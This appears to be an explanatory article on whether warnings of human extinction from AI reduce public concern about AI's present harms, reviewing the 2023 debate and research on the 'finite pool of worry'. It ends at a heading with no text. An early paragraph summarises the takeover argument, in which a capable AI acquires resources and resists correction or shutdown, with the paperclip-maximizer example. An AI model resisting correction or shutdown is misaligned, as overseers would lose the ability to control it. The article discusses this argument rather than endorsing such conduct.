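# Do warnings of human extinction from AI reduce concern about its present harms? The experimental evidence

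## The claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms

The distraction hypothesis is that warnings of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job loss. Critics of the warnings have made this claim since 2023, usually without offering evidence. It could be true or false regardless of how great the danger of extinction is. Because the claim is about cause and effect, researchers can test part of it with a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to see different material and compare their answers. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published the main test in 2025 and found no consistent trade-off between the two concerns.

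### Existential risk and present harms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in counting any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, so a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if everyone under it survived. Public debate is mostly about risks to human life. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that writers on both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" more or less interchangeably, and it settled on extinction as the primary meaning. An extinction narrative is a text, such as an open letter, a newspaper article or a paragraph in a questionnaire, that presents AI as a possible cause of extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

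People who give such warnings usually have one of two dangers in mind. The simpler one is misuse or accident, where someone might, for example, use AI to design a pathogen deadlier and more contagious than anything in nature. The other, more prominent in the literature, is an AI system whose goals conflict with human survival. As Swoboda and colleagues describe the argument, designers find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a system, and almost any goal gives a capable system reason to acquire resources and keep itself running. It may therefore resist attempts to correct it or switch it off. If it has also improved itself far beyond human intelligence, people will probably be unable to stop it. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine told to make paperclips that kills everyone because humans might turn it off and because their bodies contain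 atoms it could use.

Present harms are harms that AI already causes or is starting to cause. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, a researcher on AI and labor, and the linguist Emily Bender list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. Kasirzadeh adds leaks of personal data, mass surveillance, the energy used in training and the displacement of workers by automation. Much of the job loss people fear has yet to happen, but displacement counts as a present harm because it has begun and doesn't require machines smarter than people.

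### How the dispute arose

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments for six months. Its signatories asked whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*). At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, left Google and began warning that AI might soon surpass human intelligence and learn to destroy humanity. On May 30 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, according to Scientific American's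 *AI Is an Existential Threat*, and so did Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The signatories kept to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023).

Objections began before the statement was published. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, had organized colleagues against a military contract when she worked at Google. Within days of Hinton's resignation, she responded to him in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She agreed that talk like his was "distracting us from what's real on the ground", above all from the handful of corporations that control the technology. On May 15, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied to both Hinton and the pause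 letter. They wrote that experts had been warning about AI for many years and that the risks those experts described were already here.

The charge then spread quickly. In June Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, complained that a science-fiction story was pulling people away from problems they could start working on immediately. The same month the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes its conclusion: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." In October Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts money and legislators' attention. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute was still making the complaint in April 2024. Swoboda and colleagues record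 her telling the newspaper *El País* that the dramatic idea of AI wiping people out draws attention from "things that are really important right now".

*Nature*'s editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. But some senior people at these firms also wanted less talk of extinction. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, wanted current problems to have people's full attention and dismissed much of the rest as speculative. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president of Google, co-wrote one of the most careful versions of the argument that such talk distracts from present harms.

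People still make this claim. In *Wharton's Mollick* (Mills, 2026), an interview published by the news site Axios on November 2, 2026, the Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick said that the focus on existential risk "is stealing all the attention" from a thousand other things he expects to happen. His main example was jobs, where he wants policy that encourages firms to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. If the panic settles on "it's going to kill us all", he said, people will not be able to talk about anything else. But he also said that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse". Most of the critics of 2023 thought the danger imaginary, or nearly so, and therefore considered time spent on it wasted. Mollick thinks the danger deserves worry and objects only to what that worry displaces, so his objection rests on the distraction hypothesis alone.

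### Four premises

The charge, in the form that concerns public opinion, is a chain that starts with a text and ends with a law or a budget:

1. People notice extinction narratives and believe them, at least enough to worry.
2. People have a limited amount of concern or attention.
3. So, as concern about extinction rises, concern about present harms falls.
4. Policy and money follow public concern, and present harms lose both.

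The premise that people notice and believe the warnings shouldn't be taken for granted, since a reader may well dismiss a warning about superintelligent machines as science fiction. Whittaker, however, compared the warnings to the ghost stories children tell, which carry so much emotional weight that everyone is suddenly terrified and the story "becomes hard to disbelieve". On her account, people need hardly any evidence to believe the warnings. That is a guess about psychology, but an experimenter can test it by asking people what they believe before and after they read a warning.

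The best source for the claim that people have a limited amount of concern is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, two other university researchers and Agüera y Arcas. Most people who said that talk of extinction distracts from present harms gave no mechanism, but this essay gives one. People who call for priority on extinction also call for priority on more immediate risks, and Richards and colleagues explain why they think society cannot prioritize everything. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics cannot study every danger at once, and funders have to choose. They argue that people and institutions also have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, which produces the "collective focus of attention" visible in public debate. This cue-taking strengthens the claim, because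 one person's fixation would have little effect on public attention if everyone divided their attention independently, but when people copy one another, a vivid topic can occupy a whole public, including many who never found it convincing.

Psychologists have their own version of this idea, the finite pool of worry. On any version, though, a limit on concern does not by itself yield the conclusion that concern about present harms falls. Write W for the most worry a person can sustain, and x, p and o for her worry about extinction by AI, about AI's present harms and about everything else. A limit means only that

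x + p + o ≤ W.

Crowding out is a fall in one concern caused by a rise in another. If a person starts to worry more about extinction, her concern about AI's present harms has to fall if she is already worrying as much as she can and her other worries stay the same. It need not fall if she can take on more worry, or if she worries less about her rent or football instead. Critics who argue from finite attention have assumed, without saying so, that extinction and biased software compete mainly with each other. Perhaps they do, since both come under the heading "AI" and an editor or a minister may have room for only one AI issue.

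The shared heading could also have the opposite effect. Someone who reads that AI might end humanity may become warier of AI in general and look harder at the software that screens her job application. In that case p rises along with x, an effect known as spillover. We cannot tell by reasoning alone which effect occurs, and this is the main reason for running experiments.

Critics care most about the link from public concern to policy, but they offer the least argument for it. Politicians respond to experts, lobbyists and each other as well as to voters, and Price notes that in 2023 existential risk from AI reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. Extinction talk could therefore change a government's priorities without changing public opinion, or change public opinion without affecting what the government does.

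### Opinion, policy and problems outside AI

Three different charges go under the name of distraction, and evidence against one may leave the others untouched.

One version of the claim concerns what individuals think. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a BMJ opinion piece for doctors, puts it most plainly: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" It objects that misinformation, privacy hazards and the loss of creative work seem trivial compared with annihilation. The mechanism in *Noema* is slightly different. It is a limit on attention, which would make people think about bias less often, whereas a contrast with annihilation would make them judge bias less serious even while they were thinking about it. The contrast effect doesn't require a limit on how much people can worry, and it should appear most clearly when survey respondents rate the seriousness of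 a harm right after reading about extinction.

Another charge concerns advocacy and law, where the attention that matters is that of officials and journalists. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender accuse corporate laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and they point to the voluntary commitments AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless. The philosopher David Thorstad, in a blog post that Swoboda and colleagues summarize, argues that companies use existential risk to look safety-minded while escaping pressure over the damage they are doing now, and that politicians use it to cover their failures on present problems.

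Richards and colleagues also argue that remedies for extinction risk and for present harms can conflict, so lawmakers who cared equally about both would still have to choose. Limits on the open release of AI models make sense if the fear is an autonomous system beyond human control, but they may get in the way of rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Similarly, requiring researchers to fill in questionnaires about existential risk may take time from asking whether their results are reproducible or their models biased.

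The remaining charge is that talk of extinction distracts from problems unrelated to AI. Richards and colleagues expected that making extinction by AI a global priority would draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. They compare it with an asteroid strike, a known danger to the species on which governments spend relatively little, because it is improbable and a major effort against it would take resources from more pressing work such as the move to clean energy. A group of academic ethicists made a similar argument in a paper that the University of Washington, the university of one of them, announced under the headline *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*. They include threats to humanity from outside AI among the concerns that talk of AI doom pushes aside. Researchers cannot detect this displacement with a survey that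 covers only AI. The results could even mislead them, because a respondent whose new worry about AI replaced some of her worry about the climate would appear to have made no trade-off.

### Replies to the argument

The most common reply is that people can care about both extinction and present harms. Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*Time*, August 2023) makes this reply, as does Price, a philosopher at Cambridge and Bonn. Price argues that AI regulation has to deal with both near and distant dangers anyway, and that decisions made now limit what anyone can do later. This does not fully answer the *Noema* essay, which had already raised the point and replied that attention is finite. Price concedes that time and money are finite too, and takes this as a reason to plan for both dangers together.

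His main argument is that the more damage a disaster could do, the lower the bar for taking it seriously, a rule he calls "big bang, low bar". If a disaster would do harm L and attending to it takes resources worth c, attention is worthwhile whenever the probability of the disaster exceeds c/L, which falls as L grows. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold would make its seals fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000; its engineers, when the physicist Richard Feynman asked them, put the figure nearer 1 in 100. For AI that threatens the species, Price suggests a standard closer to that of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk. He concludes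 that *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have had the expertise to rule out extinction with the confidence that such a standard requires.

Richards and colleagues had already attacked this kind of reasoning as an AI version of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be an infinite loss. If L is infinite, the threshold is zero, and any danger of extinction, however unlikely, outranks every danger that would leave someone alive. Price thinks a similar objection is reasonable in general but does not apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts put forward are "very far from tiny".

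Price shows that extinction may deserve attention even at a low probability, but not that this attention takes nothing away from other problems. Whatever present harms lose when people turn to extinction is part of c, and according to the distraction hypothesis, c is larger than it looks. Even someone who accepts all of "big bang, low bar" may want to know how large c is.

Swoboda and colleagues criticize the claim in more detail. As they reconstruct it, the argument says that talk of existential risk has four effects: it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate debate while they argue for self-regulation, lets corporations frame discussion around the future, and turns politicians' attention to hypothetical systems. A further premise is that these effects distract from real harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it,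 and, if so, whether it would distract anyone. Investment did rise; funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth than alarm about existential risk, and it also explains the alarm. Technology executives are prominent in the debate, but executives have long been prominent in debates about their own products, and those in tobacco and energy typically played down the risks.

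They conclude that the charge is "largely unsupported", except for some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might work on cleaning a system's training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the pause letter, though anyone can check the step-by-step argument. A limitation more relevant to survey evidence is that the reconstruction deals with companies and politicians throughout, and none of its premises concerns what ordinary people worry about. A survey experiment therefore can neither confirm nor refute most of it, and the paper barely addresses the psychological claim in the *Noema* essay.

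Much of this dispute comes from different estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Richards and colleagues think it extremely unlikely, while Price thinks the probability is high enough to matter, and each side's view of where attention should go follows from its estimate. If there were a one in ten chance that AI would kill everyone within a few decades, hardly anybody would call it a distraction to worry about that more and about biased hiring software somewhat less. If the chance were negligible, any worry about extinction would be misplaced, even if it didn't reduce concern about anything else. Calling extinction a distraction therefore assumes that it is the smaller danger. An experiment can measure how much a text about extinction lowers readers' concern about bias, but not whether those readers are mistaken. This reply is weaker against Mollick's complaint than against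 most others, because he accepts the danger and still thinks the balance of attention is wrong.

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, questions the division between AI's present harms and its existential risks, on which this dispute rests. Hinton had told CNN that his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher whom Google fired in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on AI's harms to marginalized people, and that hers were not as "existentially serious" as his. Kasirzadeh cites that remark as an example of treating AI's dangers as two separate kinds. People usually picture what she calls a decisive catastrophe, in which one abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent machine, ends humanity or permanently cripples it. She also describes an accumulative existential risk, in which smaller disruptions build up over years and weaken society's ability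 to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated video and personalized propaganda have ruined public discussion, criminals can exploit household devices, and surveillance has worn down trust in government. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe any official source, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single step would threaten the species, and several elements of the scenario are widely cited as present harms of AI.

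If Kasirzadeh is right, people who worry about misinformation are already worrying about a possible cause of existential catastrophe, even if they don't think of it that way, and the two concerns need not compete. But her scenario is a thought experiment. She attaches no probability to it and calls for simulations to develop the idea. Past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity, but she argues that the modern world is so tightly connected that a failure in one region can spread everywhere. That makes a global collapse easier to imagine, though not obviously a permanent one. The two concerns could also still compete for money, because a government would have to pay for both of the measures she recommends: central, international control of the most advanced systems to address decisive risks, and a network of separate monitoring bodies to address accumulative ones.

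### What a survey experiment can test

The first three of the four premises are about people's thoughts and feelings, and an experiment can test them much better than an ordinary poll can. Suppose a poll found that people who fear extinction worry less about bias. The fear might have reduced their worry, or they might differ from other people in some other way, such as reading more science fiction and following fewer civil rights cases. A survey experiment randomly assigns some people to read the extinction narrative and others, the control group, to read something unrelated or nothing at all. On average, the groups are then alike in age, politics, reading habits and everything else before they begin. The control group's answers show what people would have said without the warning, so any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from the text.

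Researchers preregister a study by depositing their hypotheses, questions and planned analysis in a public registry before they collect the data. A survey on AI may contain dozens of questions, and a few of them will show a difference by chance alone. Researchers who have preregistered cannot pick out those few afterwards and present them as what they were looking for.

A confidence interval is a range of values around an estimate that shows how far off the estimate could be by chance. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true effect. In a hypothetical study, readers of an extinction narrative rate their concern about bias 0.1 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the control group does. The standard error, a measure of the chance variation in that difference, is also 0.1, so the interval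 is −0.1 ± 1.96 × 0.1, or roughly −0.3 to +0.1. Because the interval includes zero, the study has not detected an effect, which is called a null result. But the interval also includes a drop of 0.3 points, so anyone who considers a drop of that size important still has reason for concern.

With these tools, a researcher can check directly whether an extinction narrative makes people more worried about extinction. If it doesn't, the experiment provides little evidence about crowding out, because the concern that might displace others hasn't increased. If it does, she can see whether concern about present harms falls. She can test only indirectly whether there is a limit on how much people worry. If one concern rises and the other holds steady, there may be no limit, respondents may not have reached it, or they may have worried less about something she didn't ask about. Asking about climate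 change or war would help narrow down these explanations.

Experiments of this kind cannot test the premise that policy and money follow public concern. A questionnaire can establish that people who read an extinction narrative remain as worried about wrongful arrests as everyone else, but finding out how regulators spend their time requires looking at laws, budgets and the record of public debate.

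## Three accounts of how one worry affects another

The idea that people have a limited amount of concern comes from the psychology of risk, where researchers have seldom tested it directly. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term "finite pool of worry" to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who proposed in 1991 that people prefer to spread good and bad events over time because they have limited emotional resources for coping with them. Elke Weber, a psychologist then at Columbia University, applied the idea to public dangers in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), where she explained why global warming frightened so few people. She warned that frightening them might have a drawback, because concern about other risks goes down as worry about one goes up, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry".

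Her main evidence was an experiment that she and two colleagues ran with Argentine farmers. The farmers planned a season's crops under two scenarios, one of which included a forecast of unfavorable weather. For each scenario, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the weather and climate, the cost of supplies and the price of their harvest. With the forecast, they worried more about climate and less about politics, although nothing in politics had changed. Under both scenarios, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate. The correlations were −0.50 and −0.47, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship.

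*Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023) describes this as the only earlier experimental test of the hypothesis and notes that it had 14 participants. With so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of −0.50 runs from about −0.81 to +0.04, so chance alone could have produced the correlation. Evidence from opinion polls is suggestive at best. The share of Americans who considered climate change a very serious problem fell from 47 percent in 2006 to 35 percent in 2009, as the financial crisis developed, but Ekinci and Van Lange note that politicians were also changing what they said about climate in those years.

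Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky reported the opposite pattern in 1983. They gave students short accounts, written like newspaper stories, of one person's death from a cause such as leukemia, fire or murder, and then asked them to estimate how many people die each year from a range of causes. Students who had read a tragic story gave higher estimates across the list. The increases were no larger for causes that resembled the one in the story, though Johnson and Tversky had expected them to be. A cheerful story lowered the estimates just as broadly. On this account, which psychologists call affect generalization, a frightening text puts the reader in a bad mood, which makes everything look more dangerous.

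According to a third account, the finite pool of attention, people who attend more to one threat attend less to others but do not necessarily worry less about them. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, tested this account against the finite pool of worry in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023).

### Worry, attention and priority

Suppose a woman worries about her elderly father, who lives alone and has begun to stumble on the stairs. Then her roof starts to leak. For two weeks she thinks about little else and never gets round to reading the leaflet about stairlifts. She tells a friend that she has to deal with the roof first, but when the friend asks how worried she is about her father, she gives the same answer she would have given a month ago.

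She pays less attention to her father and ranks him lower on her list, but she worries about him as much as before. A researcher who counted her phone calls or asked her to rank her problems would conclude that worry about the roof had reduced her worry about him. Only a researcher who asked about each worry separately would find that her worry about him had not changed.

Rankings are especially misleading because one problem can move up only if another moves down. Suppose the woman's worry about her father stays at 8 out of 10 while her worry about the roof rises from 2 to 9. Her total worry has risen from 10 to 17, but her father has dropped from first place to second. Surveys that ask for a "top three" have the same problem, because if everyone names three concerns, the percentages add up to 300 however worried people are.

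*War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips* (Collins, 2025) reports a survey of this kind, in which the polling firm Ipsos questioned 40,000 people in 50 countries. War was among the top three concerns for 52 percent of respondents, and climate change for 31 percent. In the countries that Ipsos had also surveyed in 2022, the gap between climate change and the leading concern had grown from 12 percentage points to 16. That is a real change in priorities, and it may matter to politicians writing manifestos, but it could have happened without any respondent becoming less worried about the climate.

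Attention measured as a share, such as the percentage of all news stories that mention climate, has the same built-in trade-off as a ranking, but a count of stories does not, because the total can grow.

### COVID-19 and concern about the climate

The COVID-19 pandemic was a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that exposed people to something no laboratory could arrange. It was sudden, frightening and largely unrelated to the climate, so if people have a limited capacity for worry, their concern about climate change should have fallen. The effects of natural experiments are hard to isolate because researchers don't assign people to them at random and other things happen at the same time.

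Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed 2,777 UK residents in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, during a fairly strict lockdown. Surveying the same people twice removes the risk that a change in the results only reflects a different mix of people. Of four questions about how serious climate change was, answers to three did not change significantly. Answers to the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. That is 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers differ), and researchers usually treat anything below 0.1 or 0.2 as negligible. Belief that climate change is real and caused by humans rose slightly. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent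 chose COVID-19, though the two were about level when the question was about the UK alone.

Other events between the surveys might have sustained concern about the climate, including school strikes, Australian wildfires and a new British law committing the country to net-zero emissions. Evensen and colleagues doubt that these offset the pandemic's effect, because views changed no differently among respondents who had heard of the strikes or the fires than among those who had not. A limitation more relevant to the finite pool of worry is that the questions were about beliefs. Someone can go on believing that climate change is serious while feeling less troubled by it, and Evensen and colleagues ask for future studies to measure emotion more directly.

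Studies of social media found a large drop in discussion of climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, compared daily tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021 with daily COVID-19 cases and deaths. There were fewer climate tweets when cases and deaths were higher, after adjustment for media coverage, natural disasters and political events. The university's announcement, *When society worries about COVID, concerns about climate change subside* (2022), gives yearly totals of about 8 million, 5.6 million and 5.3 million climate tweets, a decline of a third, even though Twitter gained users. The remaining tweets also contained less fear and anger. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, examined every link shared on Facebook in the United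 States and found that sharing of climate content dropped by 80 percent in the spring of 2020, then recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires.

Smirnov and Hsieh took their result as support for the finite pool of worry, and Evensen and colleagues took theirs as evidence against it. Both sets of findings can be correct because, as the British Psychological Society put it in a summary of the UK research, being concerned about something doesn't necessarily mean tweeting about it. Evensen and colleagues found both patterns. Their panel's beliefs about climate change barely moved, but in the roughly 124 million UK tweets they also collected, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before March 2020 to 0.064 percent in the following six months. The addition of covid tweets to the total explains little of this fall. Tweets containing "covid" made up only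 1.5 percent of the total, and adding that many to an unchanged stream of climate tweets would have lowered the share only to about 0.143 percent.

Even the drop in fear and anger, which seems to be about feeling, may not mean that anybody became calmer, because the mix of people tweeting can change. Suppose the public posts 60 fearful climate tweets a day, and scientists and campaign groups post 40 neutral ones. When the pandemic arrives, the public posts only 20, just as fearful as before, while the scientists and campaign groups still post 40. The fearful share falls from 60 percent to 33 percent because the frightened people are tweeting about something else.

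The survey may also have missed a real drop in how much people worried about the climate from hour to hour. A question about climate change brings the subject to mind, so the answer shows how serious respondents find it when asked, which may be quite different from how often it troubles them day to day. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), a follow-up covering nearly 24 million posts from 2018 to 2022, reopened the dispute on these grounds. Using three standard word lists for detecting emotion, it found fewer expressions of fear and anxiety about the climate during surges of COVID-19. The association was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years, as one would expect if people had got used to the pandemic.

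### Measuring worry and attention together

Sisco and colleagues asked survey respondents about both worry and attention, so they did not have to compare Twitter users with survey panels. They surveyed people in Beijing, Shanghai, Milan, Rome, Dallas and New York from December 2019 to August 2020, and also tracked news and Twitter. As COVID-19 spread, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

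The changes within the survey were tiny. The regression tables for an earlier version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, cover 15,271 responses. A thousandfold rise in daily cases went with an increase in climate worry of roughly a tenth of a point or less, and a decrease of about the same size in how much people thought about climate. With so many responses, even such small differences are statistically significant. They are good evidence that climate worry did not collapse, but weaker evidence that attention to climate did. The social media data give stronger support for a limit on attention.

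A separate American sample of 5,059 people showed a much stronger link. Someone who scored one point higher on worry about COVID-19 scored about half a point higher on worry about climate change, after adjustment for party, ideology, age, income and education. Worry about immigration was hardly related to worry about COVID-19, so a general tendency to worry doesn't explain the link very well. In a poster on the research, Sisco and colleagues report that when a person's worry about COVID-19 increased, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too. They sum this up as "worry begets worry", but no one had randomly assigned the worry, so these results can't establish that one worry caused the other.

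Ekinci and Van Lange manipulated worry about the pandemic in two preregistered experiments with British adults in May 2021. Half the participants read a gloomy article about the pandemic, with photographs, and wrote down what worried them most about it. The other half read about the history of doors and wrote about what they would look for when buying a door. On a scale from 0 to 100, the pandemic article raised anxiety from 36 to 47 in the first experiment and from 32 to 47 in the second.

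The participants then said how much of a possible £10 bonus they would give to charity. In the first experiment, with 402 people, the charity worked on climate change, and those who had read about COVID-19 offered 5 pence more (95 percent interval: 56 pence less to 65 pence more). In the second, with 400 people, the charity helped refugees, and those who had read about COVID-19 offered 21 pence more (45 pence less to 87 pence more). Participants' stated intentions to protect the environment or help refugees did not change detectably either. Neither hypothesis predicted these results. Ekinci and Van Lange suggest that the two effects may have cancelled out, that the anxiety may have faded before it could influence anything, or that people in the control group may have already been so worried about the pandemic that reading an article about doors did not distract them.

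Their design is close to the one that researchers use for AI. But they measured generosity and intentions, and a person can worry more about refugees without giving them more money. Anxiety is also a general state, whereas the finite pool hypothesis is about worry over particular threats. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review of research on young people's mental health, warns against equating worry with anxiety and calls the evidence for a finite pool mixed.

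### War and other worries

Since 2024, most new evidence from Europe has gone against the finite pool of worry. *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, 2024) used surveys from 28 European countries and found that concern about the climate rose strongly between 2016 and 2021, with a small further increase during the pandemic. People who feared COVID-19 more also worried more about the climate. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, surveyed nearly 8,000 people in five EU countries in 2024 and compared their answers with those from 2020. The pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made Europeans considerably more anxious about money and physical safety, but they were still worried about climate change.

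*Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Stefkovics, 2025) compares a survey of 27,000 people completed in January 2022, just before the invasion, with another from that autumn. Fear of climate change rose in 19 of the 27 EU countries and fell in none. The weather may explain part of the increase, since the summer between the surveys was Europe's hottest on record at the time. The heat could have hidden some crowding out of climate fear by the war, though its effect would have had to be larger than the war's in nearly every country.

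A small study from Israel, *Does Climate Change Worry Decrease during Armed Conflicts?* (2024), found the reverse. It followed 202 adults from before an armed conflict into the middle of it, and their worry about climate change fell significantly. These people were living in a country at war, while most of the Europeans were watching one from a distance. In Stefkovics's data, too, fear of climate change rose slightly less in countries near the fighting. Perhaps there is a limit on worry that people reach only when a threat is close and urgent. Two studies are too few to establish this, but if there is such a limit, a paragraph in a questionnaire is unlikely to bring anyone near it.

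The effect may also depend on which worry comes first. Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, analyzed surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019 with a Lotka-Volterra model, which ecologists use for species that eat or help one another. In its simplest form, if E is concern about the environment and M is concern about the economy, the model says that

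rate of change of E = E × (r + aE + bM),

where r is the growth that concern about the environment would have by itself and a describes how it speeds up or slows down as it gets larger. If b is negative, concern about the economy crowds out concern about the environment; if b is positive, it spills over. The economy has its own equation with its own coefficients, so the influence need not be the same in both directions. Often it wasn't. Growing concern about the economy tended to push down concern about the environment, while growing concern about the environment tended to raise concern about the economy. Sotis suggests a "pyramid of worries", with basic worries such as the economy at the bottom and the environment at the top, where most other worries can displace it.

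Her data come from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, whose best-known question on public concerns asks people to choose the two most important issues. Trends based on such a question would automatically show some crowding out, as rankings do, but not spillover. Her finding that concern about the environment increased concern about the economy is therefore more surprising than her finding of crowding out.

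### Predictions for an extinction narrative

Each account makes a prediction about readers of an extinction narrative, provided that the text makes them more worried about extinction.

| Account | Rated concern about AI's present harms | Attention to those harms | Rated concern about dangers unrelated to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite pool of worry | Lower, if readers are near their limit and this is the worry that gives way | Probably lower | Lower, if these worries give way instead |
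| Finite pool of attention | Unchanged | Lower | Unchanged |
| Affect generalization | Higher | No clear prediction | Higher |

An unchanged rating is the hardest result to interpret. The finite pool of attention predicts it, but it could also occur if crowding out and spillover cancelled each other. The survey may also hide a loss of attention by naming the harm. A reader preoccupied with extinction could stop thinking about biased hiring software, yet judge it as harshly as ever when the survey mentions it.

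Researchers could avoid this problem by asking an open question before naming any harms, such as what comes to mind when people think about the dangers of AI, or by letting participants choose what to read next. Ekinci and Van Lange used the second method, asking participants to pick topics from a list. Reading about COVID-19 did not make participants less likely to choose social issues over fashion or sports. It made them more likely to choose COVID-19 in the first experiment, but not in the second.

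Most survey experiments ask their questions minutes after participants read the text, when any bad mood is still fresh and affect generalization is easiest to detect. Crowding out of attention could take weeks of headlines to develop, and a single reading would not reproduce it.

### Two dangers of one technology

Extinction by AI and discrimination by AI involve the same technology and often the same companies, so a new reason to fear one can make the other more believable. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI companies have poor control over their products. She puts the chance of serious harm from biased software at 80 percent if their control is poor and 40 percent if it isn't, which comes to 52 percent overall (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4). If an extinction narrative raises her estimate of the chance of poor control to 50 percent, her estimate for biased software rises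 to 60 percent, even though the narrative never mentioned bias.

Spillover through reasoning differs from affect generalization, which works through mood. If mood is responsible for a rise in concern after reading an extinction narrative, readers should also become more concerned about floods or burglary. If they are drawing conclusions about AI, only their concern about AI should rise.

The pandemic offers some support for the idea that related dangers reinforce each other. Sisco and colleagues found that when COVID-19 took up more of the news and of Twitter, climate change and terrorism took up less, but the economy and unemployment, which the pandemic was visibly affecting, took up more. Worries about COVID-19 and climate change were also more strongly linked among people who saw the two as similar, though similarity did not explain the whole link. By analogy, talk of extinction might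 draw attention to every AI topic and away from the climate or migration, which is the displacement Richards and colleagues feared. The analogy is loose, however, because lockdowns put people out of work, whereas a future superintelligence is not causing today's mortgage rejections.

Fear of extinction can also lead people to reason their way to less concern about some present harms. Extinction narratives usually portray AI as extraordinarily capable, which makes mass job loss more plausible. But many present harms come from systems that work badly, such as face recognition software that identifies the wrong person. A reader who has just read that AI may soon surpass human intelligence might trust such software more. An experiment that averaged concern about job loss and wrongful arrests into a single score could miss both effects because they could cancel out.

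The contrast effect described in the BMJ may also be stronger between dangers that share a technology. People may well judge the seriousness of a biased hiring program by comparing it with human extinction from AI, but few would compare it with a flood. And when asked which AI risk the government should tackle first, respondents must choose between bias and extinction, however worried they are about both.

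## The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

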